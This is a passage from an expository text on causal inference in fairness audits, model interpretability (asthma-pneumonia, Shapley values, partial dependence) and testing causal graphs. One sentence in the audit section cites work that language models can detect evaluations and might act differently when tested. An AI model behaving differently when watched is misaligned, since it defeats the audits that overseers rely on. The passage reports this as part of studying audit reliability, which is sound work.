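Their findings nevertheless conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several:

- Across 42 prompt templates, models gave less favourable advice when names suggested a racial minority or a woman, and Black women fared worst.
- In more than 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, models favoured white female-sounding names.
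- In emails about hiring decisions, models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the result depended on the wording of the prompt.
- In a preregistered replication on hiring, lending and medical triage, none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

The first two results seem to point in opposite directions for white women, although the tasks differed. The replication is by Vohra and Ravikiran, apparently in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). Without the correction, about two of the 36 comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, even if names had no effect. Choosing the comparisons in advance also prevents researchers from reporting only the striking ones. But a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is zero.

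Vohra and Ravikiran also found that asking for ratings instead of rankings changed the results about as much as the demographic signals did. This could help explain why audits disagree. Suppose a model scores two applications, identical except for a demographic signal, at 7.01 and 7.00. In a rating test the difference is negligible, but in a ranking test the same applicant ranks first every time. Either result could be relevant, depending on whether an employer uses the model to score applicants separately or to choose between them.

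### What audits leave out

Like other tests that change only demographic details, an audit can't detect effects that run through earlier schooling or pay. Measuring those effects requires data on people's lives and causal assumptions that an audit doesn't need.

Removing names from applications might not stop a model from responding to race or sex. The 2026 pain-management paper cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that résumés stripped of identifying details can still reveal demographic identity. An audit that changes only the name leaves these signals the same in both versions of the application.

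The size of an effect in an audit may also differ from its size among real applicants. Suppose a model accepts applications that score at least 70 out of 100 and adds one point for a white-sounding name. The name decides every case if all the fictitious applications score 69 without the extra point, but very few cases if most real applicants score below 60 or above 80. A model might also behave differently if it detects the test, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* cites work showing that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated.

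An employer could get a more relevant estimate by taking its own past applications, changing the names at random and running them through the model exactly as it does in practice. The estimate would hold for applicants from that period, but not for people who never applied.

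## Case reports: fitted models that exposed causal errors in data

An audit tests a feature that someone already suspects, such as a name that might signal race. Sometimes nobody knows in advance which feature will cause trouble, and researchers discover it only when they read a fitted model and notice something that a specialist doesn't believe.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they scored 0.86, while logistic regression scored 0.77. A score of 1 means the method ranked patients perfectly by risk, and 0.5 is chance.

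*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project decided not to use the networks on patients because a less accurate but readable method had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern in the records was real, though doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and this treatment was effective enough that they died less often than other patients.

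The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had got wrong. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It also associated asthma with lower risk, but researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

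Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. About 11 per cent of the patients had died. They fitted a model of the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. A reader can look up a patient's value on each curve and add the results. A total of −2.2 means a predicted 10 per cent risk of death. A very high fever adds about a point, which raises the predicted risk to 23 per cent. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. With 46 curves and 10 heat maps, it scored 0.857 on patients it hadn't seen, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest.

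The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues explain that an expert can delete the curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, a pattern the original project had missed. They suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted the question investigated before anyone changed the curves. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a physician and machine-learning researchers editing the same model together. They made a conservative change to the asthma term but noted that one might argue for a higher risk.

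The model's prediction for asthmatic patients was a good description of the records. It was a bad answer to the hospital's question, whose estimand is

P(death ∣ do(treat at home), the patient's features).

Suppose 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care but 20 per cent would die at home, and 11 per cent of other patients die. A model that correctly predicts the 5 per cent would put asthmatic patients among the first to be sent home. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records also received intensive care.

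The model presents the asthma and cancer curves in the same way, though only the cancer curve fits what doctors believe. Readers needed medical knowledge to recognise the error that the model made visible. The explanation for it came from knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, and may be incomplete. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that, among 2,469 people with severe sepsis, 21.6 per cent of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4 per cent of those without asthma. These figures don't adjust for other differences, but all the patients were critically ill, so admission to intensive care alone can't easily explain the gap. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* finds a similar pattern among Covid patients in Spain, where the odds of death were 22 per cent lower for people with asthma.

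Deleting the curve also only partly fixes the model. If asthma is removed from the data and the model is retrained, it may use related features such as wheezing partly in asthma's place. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a missing feature that is closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model, which would then probably show that asthma itself raises the risk. If that feature were the care patients received, the training data would have to include asthmatic patients who had not gone to intensive care, and there may have been very few.

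### Plausible curves and missing values

Doctors can object to a strange curve only if the model shows it. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares several kinds of additive model on intensive-care data. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Staff usually didn't measure it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. This gave a group of low-risk patients the same artificial value.

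Models built from decision trees can change abruptly from one value to the next, so they captured the anomaly at 332. They also captured oddities in blood pressure at 175, 200 and 225, which probably reflect human intervention. Smoother models missed these details. Their curves look more believable but would give a doctor no reason to ask how the hospital recorded its data.

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) describes a systematic way to find such problems. Clinicians ranked groups of intensive-care patients by risk, and researchers compared this ranking with actual death rates. A disagreement about patients with good oxygen readings led the researchers to the same problem with missing values. In another disagreement, the clinicians seemed to overestimate the risk for patients over 80 who were otherwise in fairly good condition. A disagreement between experts and a model is therefore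 a reason to investigate, and either may be wrong.

### When a curve shows the effect of an intervention

Most models have no separate curve for each feature, so researchers often draw a partial dependence plot. They set one feature to the same value s for everyone in the data, leave the other features C alone, and average the model's predictions:

PD(s) = Σ_c g(s, c) P(c).

This always describes the model g correctly. Zhao and Hastie (2019) noticed in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that this description has the same form as the correction for family wealth in the loan example, with the model's predictions in place of real outcomes.

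The plot therefore shows the average effect of an intervention on the real outcome if three conditions hold:

- The model is accurate, so that g(s, c) is close to the true average outcome for people with those features.
- The other features block all confounding between the studied feature and the outcome.
- None of the other features is an effect of the studied feature.

Adding a mediator breaks the last condition. In the loan example, suppose an analyst wants to know how a raise of 10,000 affects the bank's score, S + 5B, when people save 30 per cent of their salary. A model that predicts the score from salary alone fits 2.5S on average, and its plot correctly shows a gain of 25,000. If the analyst adds savings, the model can predict the score perfectly, but its plot holds savings fixed and shows a gain of only 10,000, so the more accurate model gives a worse answer to the causal question.

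Including a mediator in a model can reverse the direction of a curve. Zhao and Hastie use data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston, where prices tend to be higher further from the main employment centres. But in a random forest that also uses crime and other local conditions, predicted prices fall as distance increases, with most of the fall very close to the city. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people will pay more to live near the centre, all else being equal, but that central areas have drawbacks such as crime. Someone choosing between two otherwise similar areas needs the curve from the random forest. The overall relationship between price and distance is closer to the total effect of location.

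*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, in which every other feature keeps the value it had before the intervention. It proposes a "total dependence plot", which uses a causal model to update the other features and then runs the predictor on the result. In the loan example, this plot would recover the gain of 25,000 if the savings equation is right.

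Zhao and Hastie also examine air pollution in the Boston data. Predicted prices hardly change until pollution is high, and then drop sharply. To read this causally, they assume that pollution affects none of the other features, which include the share of poorer residents. This assumption is debatable, because dirty air might drive richer people away. They acknowledge that confounding could also explain the drop.

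Accuracy alone may not determine the curve a model fits for a variable. Zhao and Hastie fitted three types of model to data on 398 cars, and the models differed on whether fuel economy rises or falls with the time a car takes to accelerate, though the effect was small in all three.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

A partial dependence plot averages over everyone. To explain one person's prediction, researchers often use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the difference between that prediction and the average prediction among the features. They start with no features known, reveal the person's features one at a time, and record how much each changes the expected prediction. Because the order matters, they average over all possible orders:

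φᵢ = average over orders of [v(earlier features and i) − v(earlier features)].

Here v(K) is the expected prediction when only the features in K are known. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the unknown ones:

- Marginal: draw them from the whole population, v(K) = E[f(x_K, X_rest)].
- Conditional: draw them from people who share the known values, v(K) = E[f(X) ∣ X_K = x_K].
- Causal: draw them from the distribution that would follow an intervention, v(K) = E[f(X) ∣ do(X_K = x_K)].

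Suppose a bank calculates a score as 5B, where B is the applicant's savings, and doesn't use salary. Average savings are 18,000 overall and 22,500 among people who earn 75,000. An applicant who earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in savings scores 125,000, which is 35,000 above average. The methods divide these 35,000 points as follows.

| Method | If salary affects savings: salary / savings | If they only share a cause: salary / savings |
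|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 / 35,000 | 0 / 35,000 |
| Conditional | 11,250 / 23,750 | 11,250 / 23,750 |
| Causal | 11,250 / 23,750 | 0 / 35,000 |
| Causal, with causes always revealed first | 22,500 / 12,500 | 0 / 35,000 |

For example, revealing the salary first raises the expected score by 22,500, from 90,000 to 112,500. Revealing it after the savings adds nothing, so the average gain is 11,250.

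Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They call it "interventional" because changing one entry in the bank's file leaves the others unchanged. They object to the conditional version because it can credit a feature that the algorithm never uses, like the salary here.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) want explanations to include causes in the world. They trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington and compared two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, both about 13 degrees. The model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Marginal Shapley values explained the two predictions almost identically, mainly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, since 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

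Users of this method must supply at least a partial causal order of the features and specify whether features with no order between them share a hidden cause or affect each other. Heskes and colleagues warn that always revealing causes first makes the results fragile. Adding an arrow between two features can change the attributions substantially, even if the arrow represents an effect of zero.

The marginal version describes how the prediction changes when someone edits a feature's value in the file, while the causal version describes what the prediction would be if someone changed the feature in the world. The conditional version describes how informative a feature is, which can help an auditor notice that a model relies on substitutes for an excluded feature such as race.

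Both versions of Shapley values also have practical difficulties. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that the conditional version requires a further model of how the features are related, while the marginal version runs the predictor on combinations of feature values unlike its training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland favour the conditional version in risk management because such unrealistic combinations can produce implausibly large attributions.

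### True to the model, true to the data, and policy

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested their view that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. In one experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value. They then replaced the top features, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, as expected, because in a linear model that ranking puts the features with the largest effects on the prediction first.

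Another experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The fitted model was of a type that tends to select only one of several correlated genes. The conditional version spread credit among such genes and found more of the 40, which makes it useful for deciding which genes to test next. But it gives a gene credit for being correlated with a cause, so an explanation that is "true to the data" doesn't necessarily identify causes.

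Neither experiment shows that acting on an attribution would change a real outcome. In the loan experiment, Chen and colleagues changed entries in a file and measured the model's predictions. They didn't measure whether anyone repaid a loan, so a government that wanted fewer defaults couldn't use the ranking to choose a policy.

A model by Caruana and colleagues that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days shows the harm that could come from acting on a feature's contribution as if it were a causal effect. For one patient with a predicted risk above 92 per cent, the six largest contributions came from drugs, including one for nausea caused by chemotherapy. Withholding that drug would lower the prediction but make the patient feel worse. The drugs probably raise the predicted risk because they indicate that the patient has cancer that isn't responding well to treatment.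 Caruana and colleagues warn that their models rest on correlation, and that the curves may change when other features are added or removed. Zhao and Hastie say that their plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Readable models of treatment effects

For a decision about treatment, one can instead estimate its effect first and make the estimate readable afterwards. Kim and Bastani (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models with Causal Guarantees*, do this in four steps:

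1. Train a complex model, the "oracle", on past records to predict outcomes with and without the treatment. Their oracle includes a correction for differences between treated and untreated people.
2. Use it to predict both outcomes for every person in the records.
3. Fit a readable model, such as a small decision tree, to those predictions.
4. Subtract the readable model's prediction without treatment from its prediction with treatment.

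They prove that

¼ × error in effects ≤ 2 × imitation error + F + CF − 2σ².

The error in effects is the average squared difference between the predicted and true effects. The imitation error measures how far the readable model's predictions are from the oracle's. F is the oracle's error on the outcomes people actually had, CF is its error on the outcomes they would have had under the other treatment, and σ² is unavoidable variation.

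Researchers can measure the imitation error but not CF, which depends on outcomes nobody observes. To bound CF from the records, Kim and Bastani assume that treatment was unrelated to potential outcomes among people with the same recorded features, and that everyone had some chance of either option. If doctors send sicker patients to intensive care and the records don't capture how sick they were, the oracle will underestimate the benefit of that care, and the readable model will copy the error.

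The test used data about 747 children, some of whom had taken part in a development programme, with simulated outcomes so that the true effects were known. A decision tree with up to six levels had a typical error of 3.67 when trained to imitate the oracle and 4.31 when trained directly on the records. The oracle's error was only 0.93, so most of the imitating tree's error came from making the model simple enough to read.

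Results on real data about a job-training programme were mixed. Several simple models did better when trained directly on the records, because the oracle was no better than they were. Kim and Bastani hope that experts will notice causal problems in a readable model, as doctors did with asthma. But an underestimate of the benefit of intensive care would be harder to spot than a reversed effect, because doctors may have no firm expectation of how large the benefit should be.

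## Statistical tests of an assumed causal graph

Most fairness and recourse methods start from an assumed causal graph. A specialist may object to one of its arrows, as doctors objected to the asthma pattern. Data can also count against a graph, because most graphs imply that some variables are unrelated among cases with the same values of certain other variables.

### What a graph predicts

In the loan example, a person's group affects their salary, and their salary affects their savings:

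group → salary → savings.

Group and savings are related overall, because one group earns more. But if the graph is right, among people earning 75,000, knowing someone's group should not help predict their savings. The bank can check this in its records. If one group saved 30 per cent of its salary and the other 10 per cent, people on the same salary would have different savings depending on their group, and the graph would be wrong.

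The general rule is the Markov condition. Once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of every other variable that it doesn't affect. The probability of a whole record is then a product with one term per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ ∣ direct causes of xᵢ).

Different graphs can make the same predictions. This can happen when B is connected to both A and C, and there is no arrow between A and C.

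| Graph | A and C overall | A and C among cases with the same B |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | Related | Independent |
| A ← B ← C | Related | Independent |
| A ← B → C | Related | Independent |
| A → B ← C | Independent | Related |

In an example of the last row, A and C are the results of two coin tosses, and B is the number of heads. Knowing one result doesn't help us predict the other. But if we also know that there was exactly one head, we can work out C from A.

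The first three graphs are Markov equivalent, so we can't tell from observational data which is right, however much we have. But they imply different effects of interventions, since changing A would change C only in the first. In the loan example, we can choose the first graph because we know, from outside the bank's records, that a raise doesn't change a person's race or sex.

Some graphs make no predictions of this kind. If the only variables are salary and savings, "salary affects savings" and "savings affect salary" both fit any records. The same is true of every graph with an arrow between each pair of variables.

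### What the tests assume

If a graph implies that two variables are independent but the data show a clear relationship, the graph may be missing an arrow or a hidden confounder, or the test result may be a false positive. How people were selected for the dataset can also create a relationship.

To infer a missing arrow from an independence, we must also assume faithfulness, which means that independences in the data reflect the graph and are not due to effects that cancel out. Suppose people in an expensive city earn 10,000 more, which would add 3,000 to their savings, but higher rents reduce their savings by exactly 3,000. Savings would then be unrelated to city, even though the city affects savings in two ways. Exact cancellation is unlikely when the strengths of effects vary independently, but faithfulness is untestable, as Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald note in *Beware of the Simulated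 DAG!* (2021).

The tests themselves can be unreliable. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the form of the relationships between variables, no test of conditional independence can keep its false-alarm rate at the chosen level for every possible distribution.

### How discovery methods propose a graph

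Karimi urges explainable-AI researchers to focus on causal discovery, which means inferring a causal graph from data. Causal discovery methods fall into three main families.

Constraint-based methods use tests of independence. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour:

1. Connect every pair of variables.
2. Disconnect two variables if they are independent, either overall or among cases with the same values of some other variables.
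3. If A and C are both connected to B but not to each other, and they were independent without any need to compare cases with the same B, point both arrows at B.
4. Add any arrows that are now necessary to avoid a cycle or another pair of arrows like those in step 3.

The PC algorithm leaves a connection undirected when it cannot determine the direction, so the result is a set of Markov equivalent graphs. PC assumes faithfulness and no hidden confounders. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for them.

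Score-based methods score each graph on how well it fits the data, usually with a penalty for extra arrows, and search for the graph with the best score. Greedy equivalence search (GES) first adds arrows and then removes them for as long as this improves the score. NOTEARS instead gradually adjusts the strengths of all the arrows to minimise the prediction error, under the constraint that a certain formula equals zero, which is true only when the graph has no cycles. These methods also need assumptions about confounding and the form of the equations.

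The third family can sometimes find the direction of an arrow between just two variables by restricting the equations. LiNGAM assumes that effects are linear and that the background factors don't follow a normal distribution. For example, let A and U each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let B = A + U. If we predict B from A, the error is U, which is independent of A. If we predict A from B, the best linear prediction is B/2. The error is 0 when B is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when B is 0. The size of this error depends on B, so the arrow must run from A to B.

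If A and U followed normal distributions, the errors would be independent in both directions, so they couldn't be used to tell which direction is correct. If the real equations don't have the assumed form, the method may give the wrong direction with high confidence.

### Does a graph beat relabelled versions of itself?

The obvious way to check a graph is to count how many of its predicted independences fail in the data. Eulig and colleagues point out that this number means little without a comparison, because even a good graph will have some failures. They therefore shuffle the variable names on the graph many times and count the failures of each shuffled version. These versions make equally many predictions of the same complexity, so false alarms should affect them similarly. The result is

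p = share of shuffled graphs with no more failures than the original.

They also calculate the share of shuffled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original. If this share is large, the test can't be informative. For example, the chain A → B → C has six possible labellings, and two of them, the original and its reverse, imply the same conditional independences. So p can't be below 2/6, or 33 per cent, even if the chain is right. A chain needs at least five variables for p to fall below the usual 5 per cent threshold, because the minimum is 2/24 with four variables and 2/120 with five.

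Eulig and colleagues tried the test on three real data sets for which there was an accepted graph or a good working hypothesis.

| Data | Variables | Predictions that failed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 8% | 0.031 |
| Cars | 6 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Delays in the parts of a web application | 39 | 22% | 0.00 |

All three graphs passed at the 5 per cent level, although more than 5 per cent of their predictions failed. The car graph did better than nearly all its shuffled versions even though half its predictions were wrong. A graph can therefore pass the test despite serious errors. Eulig and colleagues call a graph that passes "corroborated (but not verified)".

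A graph that fails the test is called "falsified", which is also too strong in some cases. Failure means only that the graph was not clearly better than the same graph with random labels, which can happen when there are too few data. In the paper's simulations, even some correct ten-variable graphs failed when there were only ten observations.

The test did detect large errors. Eulig and colleagues simulated experts who added, removed or reversed arrows in the accepted graphs. On the real data, the altered graphs failed on average once there were half as many errors as arrows. In simulated data, with a stricter threshold, they failed once there were one and a half times as many errors as arrows.

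They also tested graphs that discovery methods had inferred from the protein data. The graphs from LiNGAM were significantly better than random, but those from NOTEARS and another method, CAM, were not. A discovery method may already have used the same independences to build its graph, so passing the test is evidence for the graph only if the test uses independences that the method didn't use.

### Do results on different variables agree?

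In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) propose testing a causal discovery method by running it on different subsets of the variables and looking for contradictions among the results.

The example of the expensive city shows how such contradictions can arise. Suppose the PC algorithm is first run on salary, savings and gifts from relatives. Salary and gifts are independent, but both are related to savings, so PC returns a graph in which salary affects savings. It is then run on salary, savings and city. City and savings are independent because the effects cancel, but both are related to salary, so PC returns a graph in which savings affect salary. The two graphs can't both be right, so at least one of the algorithm's assumptions must be false. Collecting more records wouldn't reveal this, because the cancellation isn't an accident of the sample.

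Faller and colleagues score a method by the share of variable pairs for which its claims about effects conflict. They tested the score on 100 simulated data sets that satisfied the assumptions of a method called RCD, and many of the results still conflicted. The score had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of wrong arrows, after adjustment for how densely connected the true graphs were.

When the score was used to choose between two settings of RCD, it picked the more accurate one for 68 per cent of the data sets and the less accurate one for 28 per cent, with ties in the rest. This is clearly better than choosing at random, but still wrong quite often.

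A method can also be consistent but useless. Faller and colleagues describe one that draws arrows from variables with low entropy, a measure of unpredictability, to those with higher entropy, and allows for a hidden common cause between every pair. It never contradicts itself because it never specifies the size of any effect. A method can also contradict itself on some subsets of variables and still find the right graph for all of them. The check is therefore better evidence of whether to trust a method than of whether a particular graph is true, and Faller and colleagues don't know how consistent a method has to be.

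### Simulated data can give away the answer

Reisach and colleagues found that the simulated data researchers use to test discovery methods often reveal the causal order by accident. If B = wA + U, then

Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(U).

Each variable is the sum of its causes' effects and its own background factor, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. In a chain where every effect and every background variance is 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on.

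To show how much differences in variance help, the researchers wrote a deliberately simple method, sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then predicts each one from those before it, keeping only the useful predictors. In their simulations, more than 94 per cent of causal paths on average led from a lower variance to a higher one, and sortnregress did about as well as two advanced methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM. When the researchers rescaled all the variables to have the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse.

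Variances in real data depend on the units used. In the loan example, savings vary less than salaries when both are in dollars, so sortnregress would put savings first and get the order wrong. Recording savings in cents would reverse the order. In the protein data, only 57 per cent of causal paths ended at a variable with a higher variance than the one they started from, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

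Rescaling doesn't remove every clue to the arrows' direction. In the chain with variances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87 both before and after rescaling. A method could guess that the arrows run towards the stronger correlations, and Reisach and colleagues showed that this rule beats chance on simulated chains. They recommend including simple methods like theirs in future comparisons to show how much a more complicated method adds.

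### Tests against gene experiments

In cells, researchers can intervene on a large scale by using the gene-editing technology CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene at a time. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022), in *CausalBench*, used two such data sets, each with about 160,000 human cells. One covers interventions on 622 genes and the other on 383. Nobody knows the true graph, so they checked the methods' claims against cells that they had held back:

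- If a method draws an arrow from gene A to gene B, reducing A's activity should change B's. The first score is the average size of this change, and higher is better.
- If a method's graph has no path from A to B, reducing A's activity shouldn't affect B. The second score is the share of such pairs for which a statistical test found an effect, and lower is better.

These are some results for the data set with 622 genes:

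| Method | Uses interventions? | Average change | Missed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCDI-G | Yes | 0.183 | 18.2% |
| Sortnregress | No | 0.171 | 18.4% |
| GES | No | 0.164 | 18.5% |
| NOTEARS (linear) | No | 0.164 | 18.8% |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 18.3% |
| PC | No | 0.152 | 18.7% |
| GRNBoost | No | 0.133 | 12.6% |

GIES, a version of GES that also uses interventions, did no better than GES. Sortnregress beat most of the causal methods on the first score. GRNBoost, which only looks for genes that help to predict other genes, missed the fewest effects because it drew a great many arrows. Chevalley and colleagues compared the graphs with databases of known interactions. GRNBoost found 68 per cent of these interactions, but only 22 per cent of its arrows matched one, compared with 26 per cent of randomly chosen arrows.

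The comparison put several of the causal methods at a disadvantage. PC, GES and GIES were too slow to run on all the genes at once, so the researchers ran them on groups of 30. A gene outside a group can be a common cause of two genes inside it, which violates the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. Genes can also affect each other in loops, which most of these methods don't allow.

The scores also can't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. If A affects C only through B, reducing A still changes C, so a wrong arrow from A to C earns credit. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a later competition on the same data, in which the winning entries scored much better than earlier methods. One of the best, BetterBoost, ranks pairs of genes mainly by whether an intervention on the first gene significantly changes the second,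 which is very close to what the scores measure. The improvement shows that methods can make better use of experiments, but not that they can separate direct causes from indirect ones.

*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tests six methods on simulated and real cells. Its accuracy score for the simulations is 1 for a perfect graph and penalizes false arrows more than missing ones. With ten genes and no measurement noise, DCDI scored 0.90 and AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated examples, scored 0.92. "Mean Difference", which compares each gene's average activity with and without an intervention, scored 0.80. With 40 genes and realistic noise, Mean Difference did best.

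On real melanoma cells, Mean Difference again tended to score highest. Most of the scores favoured this method because they rewarded large changes after interventions, which it is designed to find. But it also did best when the researchers compared the graphs with known groups of related genes, though all the methods did fairly poorly on this measure.

The methods also produced very different graphs. With all 221 genes, any two graphs shared at most 4.8 per cent of the arrows that appeared in either, so at least one graph in each pair must have been mostly wrong or very incomplete. Sprengel and Velten advise biologists to interpret the graphs with caution.

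### Graphs proposed by language models

People can also ask a language model for a graph, giving it only the variables' names. In the framework for fairness through activation steering, for example, language models are a possible source of causal knowledge.

Tests on famous examples can't show whether a language model can work out causes it has never read about or is only remembering a published graph. The protein data appeared in 2005, and researchers have often used the accepted graph as a benchmark, so a model that lists its 19 arrows may just be repeating them. To test whether a model can infer causes from new data, researchers could use experiments done after its training, or give it measurements without meaningful names.

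Graphs that a language model recalls from the literature can still be useful, since experts also rely on what they have read. But the literature may describe a different population from the one in the data. Eulig and colleagues' test also applies to these graphs. If the model hasn't seen the data or papers about them, its graph can't have been fitted to them, so passing the test would be better evidence for that graph than for one inferred from the same data.

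### What a passed test supports

Suppose the bank finds no relationship between group and savings among people on the same salary. This supports leaving out a direct arrow from group to savings in the graph it uses to measure fairness. The strength of that support depends on the number of records. If the true correlation at a given salary were 0.1, a standard test would detect it only about one time in six with 100 records, but almost always with 10,000.

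The same result would not support every use of the graph. As the car data show, a graph may pass overall because of predictions unrelated to the arrow in question. Recourse depends heavily on whether salary affects savings or the reverse, which independence tests often can't determine. Li and colleagues sensibly look for actions that work under every equivalent graph. The tests can also miss some hidden confounders. They would usually detect a common cause of salary and savings here, because it would make group and savings related among people on the same salary. But they would miss a common cause of group and salary that affects savings only through salary, because the predicted independence would still hold. The bank would then misjudge how much group affects salary.

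These tests cannot support some fairness analyses. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model connects every pair among the protected attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome, so it implies no independence between them that a test could check. The decomposition of deaths in intensive care depends on medical knowledge about what belongs in each set, and on the assumption that nothing important is missing.

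Even a correct graph does not show how large an effect is, or whether thrifty people stay thrifty after a raise. The bank would need other evidence, such as how people's balances changed after an employer raised everyone's pay, before telling the refused applicant that earning 10,000 more would add 3,000 to their savings.
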